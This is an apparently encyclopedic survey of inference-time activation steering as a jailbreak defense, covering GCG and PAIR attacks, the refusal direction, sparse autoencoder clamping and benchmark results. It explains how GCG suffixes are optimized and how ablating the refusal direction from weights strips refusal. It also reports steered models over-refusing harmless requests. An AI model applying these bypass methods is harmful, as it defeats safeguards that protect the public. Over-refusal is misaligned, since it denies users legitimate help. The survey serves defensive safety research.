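# Inference-time representation steering as a defense against jailbreaks

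## Jailbreaks, refusal and activation steering: the basics

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while the model runs. It edits the activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, without changing the weights learned in training. Researchers first used it to shift attributes such as topic and sentiment. Since 2023 they have also tried it as a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimized to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The defense pushes the activations back toward the state in which the model refuses.

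### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model's developer first trains it to predict text from a large scrape of the internet, including objectionable material. At that point, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It learns to refuse in further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The finished model helps with ordinary requests and refuses dangerous ones, usually with one of a few apologetic phrases.

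All this makes refusal likely, but it does not delete what the model learned about the forbidden subject. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026), a benchmark for jailbreak repairs, cites research suggesting that safety behavior can rest on fragile patterns in the output rather than on anything robust inside the model, a fragility that jailbreaks exploit.

### The main families of jailbreak

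The oldest kind of jailbreak is a handwritten template with a slot for any harmful request. The surrounding text may state that the usual rules no longer apply, or instruct the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. Role-play attacks are similar, but they place the request inside a story or assign the model a character who would not object to it. Other attacks use another language model to write the prompt. In PAIR, a common example, an attacking model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt, repeating this until the target complies. The resulting prompts are fluent and resemble what a person might type.

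Gradient-optimized suffixes usually look like gibberish. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request q intact and appends a suffix s. The search looks for the suffix that makes an agreeable opening y, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

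L(s) = −log p(y | q, s)

This formula doesn't include the harmful answer. The attacker only needs the first few words, because a model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. In each round, the algorithm uses the model's gradients (estimates of how the loss would change if a piece of the suffix changed) to shortlist replacements. It then tries a batch of single swaps from the shortlist and keeps the best one.

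A single suffix can work for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful behaviors and tested it on 100 others, where it worked on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on some commercial models of 2023 whose internals the researchers could not see. Those figures are now dated, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) still describes GCG as a standard benchmark.

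The strength of each attack family depends heavily on the target model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the following attack success rates, the percentage of harmful requests that obtained a harmful answer. The requests come from HarmBench, a standard test set, and HarmBench's own classifier judges the answers.

| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
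|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| PAIR | 7.5 | 15.0 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| GCG, a new suffix for each request | 34.5 | 28.0 | 79.5 | 83.5 |

Hand-written jailbreaks rarely work on Llama-2, but they succeed on more than a quarter of requests to Qwen. A defense can therefore look impressive or superfluous purely because of the model and attack its developers chose to test.

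### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, the vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector already there. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is the activation that steering edits. If x is the activation at one position, a layer does two things, leaving out some technical detail:

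x̃ = x + Attention(x and all earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention term comes from several attention heads, units that bring information from earlier positions into the current one. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

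Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector injected at layer 14 reaches the later layers along with the model's own contributions. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reads activations at the last token because attention can gather information from the whole prompt there.

Chat software wraps the user's text in a template, which puts a few fixed marker tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. At these post-instruction tokens, the model has processed the whole request but not yet generated any of the answer, so they are a natural place to look for signs that it will refuse.

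### From "Love" minus "Hate" to representation engineering

Editing activations to control text predates chat models. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations toward a chosen attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new optimization for every vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtraction could produce a steering vector without optimization. Its method, activation addition, runs two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes an unrelated prompt. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and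 the best choice of layer, GPT-2-XL brought up weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without the vector.

The same year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) turned this into a broader program of reading concepts from activations and then controlling them. The paper includes an early steering defense against jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy, even when the requests included a hand-written jailbreak or an adversarial suffix, so the model was complying with requests whose harmfulness was still detectable in its activations.

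In a test on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful, adding the direction during generation raised refusal of harmful requests under a GCG-style suffix from 16% to 81%. It also lowered the rate of following plain harmless instructions from 94% to 86%. A variant that strengthens or weakens the harmfulness signal depending on what is already there did slightly better, refusing 83% of the harmful requests and following 88% of the harmless ones.

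A vector from a single pair of prompts picks up a lot of noise. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so the two prompts differed in little besides the behavior being tested. They tested seven behaviors, including refusal. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.56 with the refusal vector subtracted and 0.86 with it added.

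In these experiments, when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) already asked for refusal, adding the vector slightly lowered the probability instead of raising it, from 0.95 to 0.92. Large multipliers also degraded the text. Still, steering is attractive because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, changes no parameters and adds little overhead at run time.

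### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues applied the averaging method to refusal itself. For each model they ran 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and post-instruction token, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging tends to cancel features specific to single prompts and keeps those that separate the groups. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction token. The researchers chose among these using another 32 prompts per group. They kept the vector that best caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, while otherwise changing the model's behavior little.

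To add the direction, they intervened at the layer it came from and at every token position:

x ← x + r

Since r is exactly the gap between the two averages, this shifts the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. To remove the direction, an operation known as ablation, they worked at every layer and position. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1,

x ← x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The product r̂ᵀx measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the subtraction brings that to zero.

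The researchers both added and ablated the direction in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After the addition, models refused harmless Alpaca instructions that they normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. After the ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to carry them out. This is better evidence than a correlation between the direction and refusal, because adding or removing the direction changed the models' behavior.

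The "single direction" in the title is somewhat overstated, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to requests that are too vague or that exceed the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between these directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. Ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the categories unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, also cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that can mediate refusal.

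Joad and colleagues got nearly the same result whichever of their 11 directions they added. As they steered more strongly, the model refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced, so the choice among them matters fairly little to a defender.

The method also varies between papers. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers, regardless of whether they are harmful, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same contrast on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For plain requests to a well-behaved model, sorting prompts by refusal mostly gives the same groups as sorting them by harmfulness. The groups differ on successful jailbreaks, which are harmful but get an answer.

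### Why put the direction back

Arditi and colleagues also examined what an adversarial suffix does to the refusal direction. With the suffix in place, harmful instructions no longer produced the usual strong component along r. Attention heads that normally help to write that component had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. If this is how the attack works, the remedy more or less suggests itself: add back what the suffix has suppressed. In the notation of Sheng and colleagues, with h for the activation,

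h ← h + λr

where λ is the steering strength. There is no universal scale for it. With vectors of length 1, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 on Gemma-2-9B-IT and 2.5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a strength means something only alongside its model, its layer and the length of its vector.

The suffix experiment tested only one suffix on one model, Qwen 1.8B, and the paper describes this part of the work as preliminary. Later papers, including Derya and Sunar's, nonetheless cite it as a general account of how GCG succeeds. The experiment also does not show whether role play and machine-rewritten prompts suppress refusal in the same way. The other half of the causal result, that adding r induces refusal, has stronger support because it held across all 13 models. A defense could in principle work through this effect alone.

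This finding also appears to conflict with the Vicuna experiment, in which harmfulness stayed readable when a suffix was added. The two findings are compatible if models represent "this is harmful" separately from "refuse". *Minionese* describes evidence for this from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separable refusal direction at the post-instruction token. A jailbreak could then suppress refusal while leaving the recognition of harm intact. That would help designs that switch steering on only when a detector fires, since the detector could still pick up the harmfulness.

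### Who has to hold the weights

This defense assumes that the defender hosts the model and can read and change its activations, while the attacker sends prompts and receives answers. An attacker who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the steering vector out.

Such an attacker can do worse. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights themselves, by removing the component along r̂ from every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

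W ← W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Altering the model this way takes no gradient-based training and no examples of harmful answers. On HarmBench, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. An attacker who controls the machine can remove both the system prompt and any steering vector. Steering therefore cannot protect models released with open weights, even though researchers run nearly all their experiments on such models, as stand-ins for hosted ones.

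The GCG attack needs gradients, which customers of a hosted model do not ordinarily get. They have to optimize the suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers to the hosted one.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Papers on jailbreak defenses often report two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, often ones that merely sound dangerous. Evaluations of a steering defense need to include both, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

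Neither number is very informative unless the reader knows which prompts it was measured on. Canesse and colleagues sent 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak datasets to eight open-weight models, and an automatic judge classed 6,380 of the 122,512 replies, about 5%, as unsafe answers to the request. From these they selected 50 clear failures per model, so the undefended ASR on that selection is 100% by construction. Joad and colleagues balanced one of their test sets so that the unsteered model scores exactly 50% on both refusal and over-refusal. Results also depend on how attempts are counted. In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues report 47.4% against GPT-3.5 with one suffix and 86.6% when a request counts as broken if any of several suffixes works.

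The choice of judge can also distort the measured attack success rate. Early papers judged replies by searching for stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of strings, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule can count meaningless text as a successful attack while excluding a full set of harmful instructions that mentions the act is illegal.

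Steering makes this problem worse because too strong a vector can garble the output. A garbled reply to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase, so a phrase counter records no over-refusal even though the reply is useless. If the question is harmful, the phrase counter records a successful attack, while a classifier of harmful content would record a safe answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one based on refusal phrases and one from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

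Judge models are better than phrase lists but still make mistakes. WildGuard, which Canesse and colleagues used, was 92.6% accurate when checked against human judgment, so about one label in fourteen was wrong. When two defenses differ by only a few points, the judge's errors may explain the gap.

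## Adding a refusal vector to every prompt

The simplest steering defense, known as always-on steering, adds the same refusal vector at the same strength to every prompt the model receives. It has no detector for harmful prompts. Researchers usually compare more selective methods against it.

### The recipe

*AdaSteer* (2025), a paper on a more elaborate defense, reduces activation steering to two steps, deriving a vector and adding a scaled copy of it. In practice, the defender has to make several more decisions.

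The vector r is usually the refusal direction, with one candidate per layer. The harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it should ideally match in length and style, so that the vector does not also capture those differences. Some prompts are held out for testing.

To choose among the layers, the defender can test each candidate's effect on refusal, as Arditi and colleagues did. It takes less computation to pick the layer where the two groups of activations lie furthest apart. That separation shows that the model represents the difference at that layer, but adding the vector there may not change the model's answer. Very early layers are usually a poor choice. Shen, Zhao and colleagues found in *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) that in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless prompts were still mixed together at layer 4 and separated only deeper in the model.

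The defender must also decide which token positions to edit. Some methods edit every position, some only the last token of the prompt, and some only the first few tokens of the answer. Editing only the last prompt token disturbs the model least. Editing every position keeps pushing the model toward refusal throughout a long answer, but is more likely to garble the text.

That leaves the steering strength, α (written λ in the previous section). The defender tries several values on the prompts set aside, as Canesse and colleagues did for every method they compared, and counts refusals of both harmful and harmless ones. Once α is fixed, the model makes the same replacement at each chosen layer and position for every user:

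h ← h + αr

### A worked example

Suppose r has length 1, and define a prompt's score as s = r·h, the projection of its activation on the refusal direction. Since r·r = 1, the score after steering is

r·(h + αr) = s + α

Steering therefore raises every score by exactly α. Now suppose that the model refuses whenever the score is above 5. With invented scores for four prompts, adding 3 has the following effect:

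| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 11 | Refused, as before |
| The same request, jailbroken | 3 | 6 | Now refused |
| Ordinary question | 0 | 3 | Answered, as before |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 2.5 | 5.5 | Now refused, wrongly |

Adding 3 to every score is equivalent to lowering the refusal threshold from 5 to 2. The defense makes the model more likely to refuse in general, but no better at distinguishing the jailbreak from the harmless question.

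A defender could still choose an α that handles all four prompts correctly. An α of 1 is too small, because the jailbroken request only reaches 4 and the model answers it. With an α above 2 and up to 2.5, the model refuses the jailbroken request and still answers the harmless question. This range exists only because the jailbroken request started with a higher score than the harmless question. A better jailbreak with a score of 1 would need an α above 4, which would raise the harmless question above 6.5, so the model would refuse that too. No single α can fix this, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order.

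Real models have no sharp threshold, and the layers after the edit can respond differently to the same push on different prompts. But the problem in the last row of the table does occur in real models. In tests by Canesse and colleagues, four models with always-on steering answered only 28% to 67% of harmless prompts that resembled a jailbreak in wording or structure, compared with 97% to 99% without it.

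### Too little and too much

Raising α too far makes the model wrongly refuse harmless questions and eventually makes its text incoherent. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explained the incoherence with a simplified model and tested its predictions on eleven language models. They steered toward twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and coding, but not refusal, so their results indicate the general pattern and not which values of α a defense should use.

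As the steering strength α grows, the share of answers that show the intended concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then rising steeply, then leveling off. A strength that is slightly too low may therefore have almost no effect.

Meanwhile the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Near zero, the increase in its prediction loss is approximately

ΔCE ≈ cα²

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and c depends on the model and the vector. There is no term in plain α because training has already brought the loss to a minimum, so a tiny push in any direction costs very little. Doubling a small α roughly quadruples the cost. The researchers found this U-shaped curve around zero in every model they tested, using a million tokens of web text.

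At very large α, the loss stops rising because the output no longer depends on the prompt. A transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. When αr is much longer than h, the rescaled sum is almost entirely r, whatever the user wrote. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In some models, punctuation dominated the output at intermediate strengths and the answers degenerated.

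Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α in two steps. The defender first finds the largest α at which the model still writes sensibly and responds to its prompt, then looks below that value for the strongest effect that stays within a fixed limit on the drop in quality. For a jailbreak defense, false refusals should count toward that limit, because a loss measured on web pages would hardly change if the model started refusing harmless questions.

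In sample outputs published by Shen and colleagues, a model steered at α = 0.28 refused a question about racist letters that an attacker had rephrased in the past tense to evade refusal training, but still wrote a letter celebrating a colleague's marriage. At α = 0.51, it refused to write the friendly letter as well, in fluent English. Over-refusal can begin well before the text breaks down, so fluent output is not a sign that the steering strength is safe.

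Usable strengths again differed widely between models. In the same study, answers from Llama-3-8B became incoherent above a strength of about 0.6, while those from Gemma-2-9B stayed coherent up to about 16.

### Refusal Activation Steering

In *Always Refuse*, a student abstract at the AAAI conference, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested a version of the basic recipe, which they call Refusal Activation Steering, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged activations at the first token of the answer over about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. They chose layer 20, which separated the two groups most clearly among the last 40% of layers, and added the refusal vector there during the first few steps of the answer.

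The abstract advertises a refusal rate about 52% higher and an attack success rate about 40% lower. Both are relative changes. In absolute terms, each figure moved by about 21 percentage points:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 41.3% | 51.9% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal Activation Steering | 62.8% | 31.3% |

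This is a clear improvement on the reminder, but nearly a third of the attempts still succeeded. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The refusal rate in the table combines both kinds, so a wrongly refused harmless prompt counts as an improvement. Counted separately, refusals rose from 45.1% to 68.6% on the harmful prompts and from 5.2% to 7.1% on the harmless ones.

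That last increase is about four extra refusals out of 210, which is encouraging but too few to support much of a conclusion about over-refusal. The abstract also claims that steering does not reduce the model's usefulness, but it reports no test of knowledge or reasoning. The defense worked best where the harmful intent was explicit. Its failures typically involved technical subjects, such as chemical mixtures, where the request could plausibly be read as harmless.

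Borah and colleagues define their vector as the safe average minus the unsafe one, the reverse of the usual order. Adding it with a positive strength should therefore push the model away from refusal. The abstract doesn't give the strength or explain the sign, so reproducing the result will require the released code.

### Jailbreak Antidote

Shen and colleagues made two changes to the method. They pool the activations of harmful and harmless prompts and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations vary most, instead of subtracting averages. This uses no labels, but it gives a refusal direction only if harmfulness is the biggest difference among the prompts. With a badly chosen set of prompts, the direction could represent topic or length instead.

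They then keep only the 5% of the direction's coordinates with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. With d for the direction, scaled to length 1, and m for a mask of ones and zeros, the edit is

h ← h + α(d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. They apply it at several layers, but only at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, it changes about 205 of them.

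Computing the directions beforehand took 54 seconds for Llama-3-8B and about five and a half minutes for the largest model. Steered models answered harmless questions at almost their normal speed.

The main test combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with ten attacks, including GCG, PAIR, five hand-written templates and rewrites into the past or future tense. The table below shows attack success rates, calculated from the share of blocked attempts reported in the paper. The win rate is the share of harmless tasks on which an automatic judge preferred the steered model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no difference.

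| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |

The study also covers Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, but it reports the same attack results for both, to the decimal, under every defense. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the table omits both models. The researchers suggest that larger models benefit more, but the contrast between the equally sized Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B shows that something other than size matters a lot.

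These numbers probably overstate how well the defense works. The judge rated each reply from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a successful jailbreak, so a mostly harmful answer could count as a successful defense. The attack prompts came from earlier studies, and nobody had optimized them against the steered models. In a smaller test with newly generated attacks on Llama-3-8B, 5% to 9% succeeded. The paper also does not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing each model's final α.

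Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, ran Jailbreak Antidote as a baseline for their own defense, with seven attacks and two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, Jailbreak Antidote | Over-refusal, no defense | Over-refusal, Jailbreak Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 23.4% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 30.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% |
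| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

The Llama result is close to the original, but the Gemma result is far worse. On Gemma, the defense made no difference to attacks that used a hand-written role-play template, a cipher or other languages, and 94% to 100% of them succeeded with or without it. Dang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to expect the original averages to hold for new attacks.

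### Does editing fewer coordinates limit the damage?

Leaving 95% of the coordinates unchanged plausibly preserves more of the other information about the prompt that the residual stream carries. The small entries of d may also be mostly noise from the particular prompts used to compute it. But models do not generally store one concept per coordinate, so changing 205 numbers can still disturb many concepts.

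Shen and colleagues tested this by varying the share of coordinates. At the same α, editing all of them sharply lowered the win rate on harmless tasks, while editing 5% barely affected it and still blocked many more attacks than no defense. They conclude that safety information is sparse. But they didn't lengthen the vector again after removing 95% of its entries, so the 5% version was also a weaker push. If the kept coordinates hold a share q of the direction's squared length, the shift along d is only

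α d·(d ⊙ m) = αq

If q = 0.4 in the worked example, an α of 3 raises each score by only 1.2. The model then answers the harmless question that sounds dangerous, which scores 3.7, but it also answers the jailbroken request, which scores 4.2. Restoring the full shift of 3 requires an α of 7.5, which increases the total length of the edit from 3 to about 4.7. The sparse edit changes fewer numbers, so it has to change them more to produce the same shift toward refusal.

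A fairer test would compare the two versions at strengths that block the same share of attacks. The paper does plot win rate against blocked attacks over a range of strengths, and its authors think the plots favor 1% or 5% of the coordinates. They also call the results for 5% and 100% on Llama-3.1-8B nearly identical. So a small share of the coordinates seems to be enough to steer refusal, but the evidence that this preserves the model's other abilities is weak.

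## Steering through sparse autoencoder features

Jailbreak Antidote edits only a few coordinates of the activation, but each coordinate helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable concept, such as legal language or apologizing. A defender could then strengthen refusal without changing anything else.

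### Encoding, clamping and decoding

The encoder converts an activation h into a list of feature values z, and the decoder converts the list back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Researchers train the encoder and decoder on activations from a large body of text to reconstruct each activation closely using few features.

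In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested an early defense of this kind. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. The SAE has 24,576 features, at most 32 of which can be active at any token.

To steer the model, they clamp a feature, which means setting its value to a chosen number c regardless of what the encoder computed. The decoder then turns the edited list back into an activation. Because the reconstruction is never exact, the researchers also compute the error, e = h − ĥ, before the edit and add it back afterwards. Otherwise the later layers would lose whatever the SAE had failed to capture. If feature i has value z_i and direction w_i, everything else cancels and the next layer receives

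h + (c − z_i)w_i

Clamping is therefore activation steering along w_i, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. With c = 12, a token where the refusal feature has an activation of 3 gets a push of 9, and a token where it is inactive gets a push of 12, so the push is largest where the model shows the least sign of refusing. Unlike always-on steering, clamping sets the feature to the same level on every prompt, which removes any differences in its activation between prompts.

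### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues drew their candidate features from Phi-3 Mini's refusal of a single prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. In that refusal, 52 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers clamped each of these to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and kept feature 22373, which increased refusal of unsafe requests the most.

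The main tests used prompts from WildGuard, which include role play and hypothetical scenarios, and from XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Three benchmarks measured ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and GSM8K (grade-school math).

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
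| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

On WildGuard, a clamp value of 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 points for unsafe prompts and 35 points for safe ones, so it did not make refusals more selective.

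The drop in accuracy is more surprising, because the model steered toward refusal gave more wrong answers instead of declining to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as math, and the steered model picked answer C far more often than any other. At a clamp of 12, it scored 36%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

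The strength of the steering is a more likely cause of this damage than the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, although the researchers did not establish a mechanism. When they ran the model on reconstructed activations without steering, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points and GSM8K rose slightly. The problem also doesn't seem specific to refusal. Amplifying a philosophy feature found in the same way sometimes did even more damage, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found that statistics computed before steering partly predict how cleanly a feature steers, but it did not test refusal features specifically.

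The result also looked worse than it had to because the feature was chosen by how much it increased refusal, which favors features that make the model refuse safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. With the runner-up, feature 20528, clamped at 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe and 19.5% of safe WildGuard prompts, a gap of 60 points. The gap was 52 points without steering and only 28 with the chosen feature at the same clamp. With the runner-up, GSM8K also stayed at 76.9%, though MMLU still dropped to 57.5%.

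Much lower clamps were enough against GCG. Clamping both features to 4 cut the attack success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by 3 points and the GSM8K score rose by 2. The attackers had optimized the GCG suffixes against the unsteered model. PAIR was harder to stop: clamping feature 22373 alone to 6 cut PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 82%. The rate fell to 10% only at a clamp of 12, where the model had lost much of its ability. This fits the idea that GCG works by suppressing refusal, while PAIR's fluent rewrites work at least partly in some other way. But the two tests steered different sets of features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

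The same trade-off appeared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Clamping the better of two refusal features to 2.5 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. At a clamp of 3, GSM8K accuracy fell to 7.1%. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search on Qwen3 models and also found features that induce refusal. The experiment aimed to make the model refuse every request, harmful or not, so it demonstrates control over refusal but not a usable defense.

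O'Brien and colleagues recovered most of the losses by clamping only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of the unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of the safe ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU. The classifier came from the same project as the test prompts, which probably improved these results.

### CC-Delta: features that a jailbreak changes

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, choose their features differently. They look for features whose values change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), has five steps:

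1. Pair each harmful request with a jailbroken version that contains it word for word.
2. Run both prompts through the model and encode only the tokens of the request itself. Average each feature over those tokens, and subtract the jailbroken average from the plain one.
3. Discard features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these more likely reflect the style of the templates. Of the rest, keep those that a statistical test finds to shift consistently in one direction.
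4. Rank the remaining features by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and select the top n.
5. While the model runs, add the average shift of the selected features to their current values, multiplied by a steering strength α. Then decode and add back the reconstruction error.

The second step is the main idea. The request's tokens are the same in both prompts, so any difference in their activations comes from the surrounding text. But a token's activation depends only on the text before it, so adding a suffix after the request doesn't change these activations. The method therefore can't learn from GCG pairs, and the study doesn't include GCG attacks.

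The fifth step turns out to be simpler than it looks. The average shift Δ and the selection m (a list of ones and zeros) are fixed in advance, so the whole operation reduces to

h ← h + v, where v = αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

CC-Delta is always-on steering with a carefully chosen vector. The defender needs the SAE only to compute v and can then discard it, which avoids making the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. CC-Delta still has the basic weakness of always-on steering, which is that every prompt gets the same adjustment.

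### How well CC-Delta works

Assogba and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for four chat models. They selected features using five handwritten jailbreak templates and tested on those five, a sixth template, six attacks that rewrite the request, and PAIR. The closest baseline is a dense vector, the average difference between raw activations on plain and jailbroken prompts. The study also includes a second dense method, a safety reminder in the prompt, two fine-tuned defenses and OpenAI's moderation filter.

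The table gives safety scores on the 12 attacks other than PAIR. The score is 100 minus the average harmfulness rating from two automatic graders, so it isn't directly comparable with an attack success rate. For the two steering methods, the researchers chose the safest setting that lowered scores on MMLU, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 points each.

| Model | No defense | Reminder in prompt | Dense vector | CC-Delta | Moderation filter on prompts |
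|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

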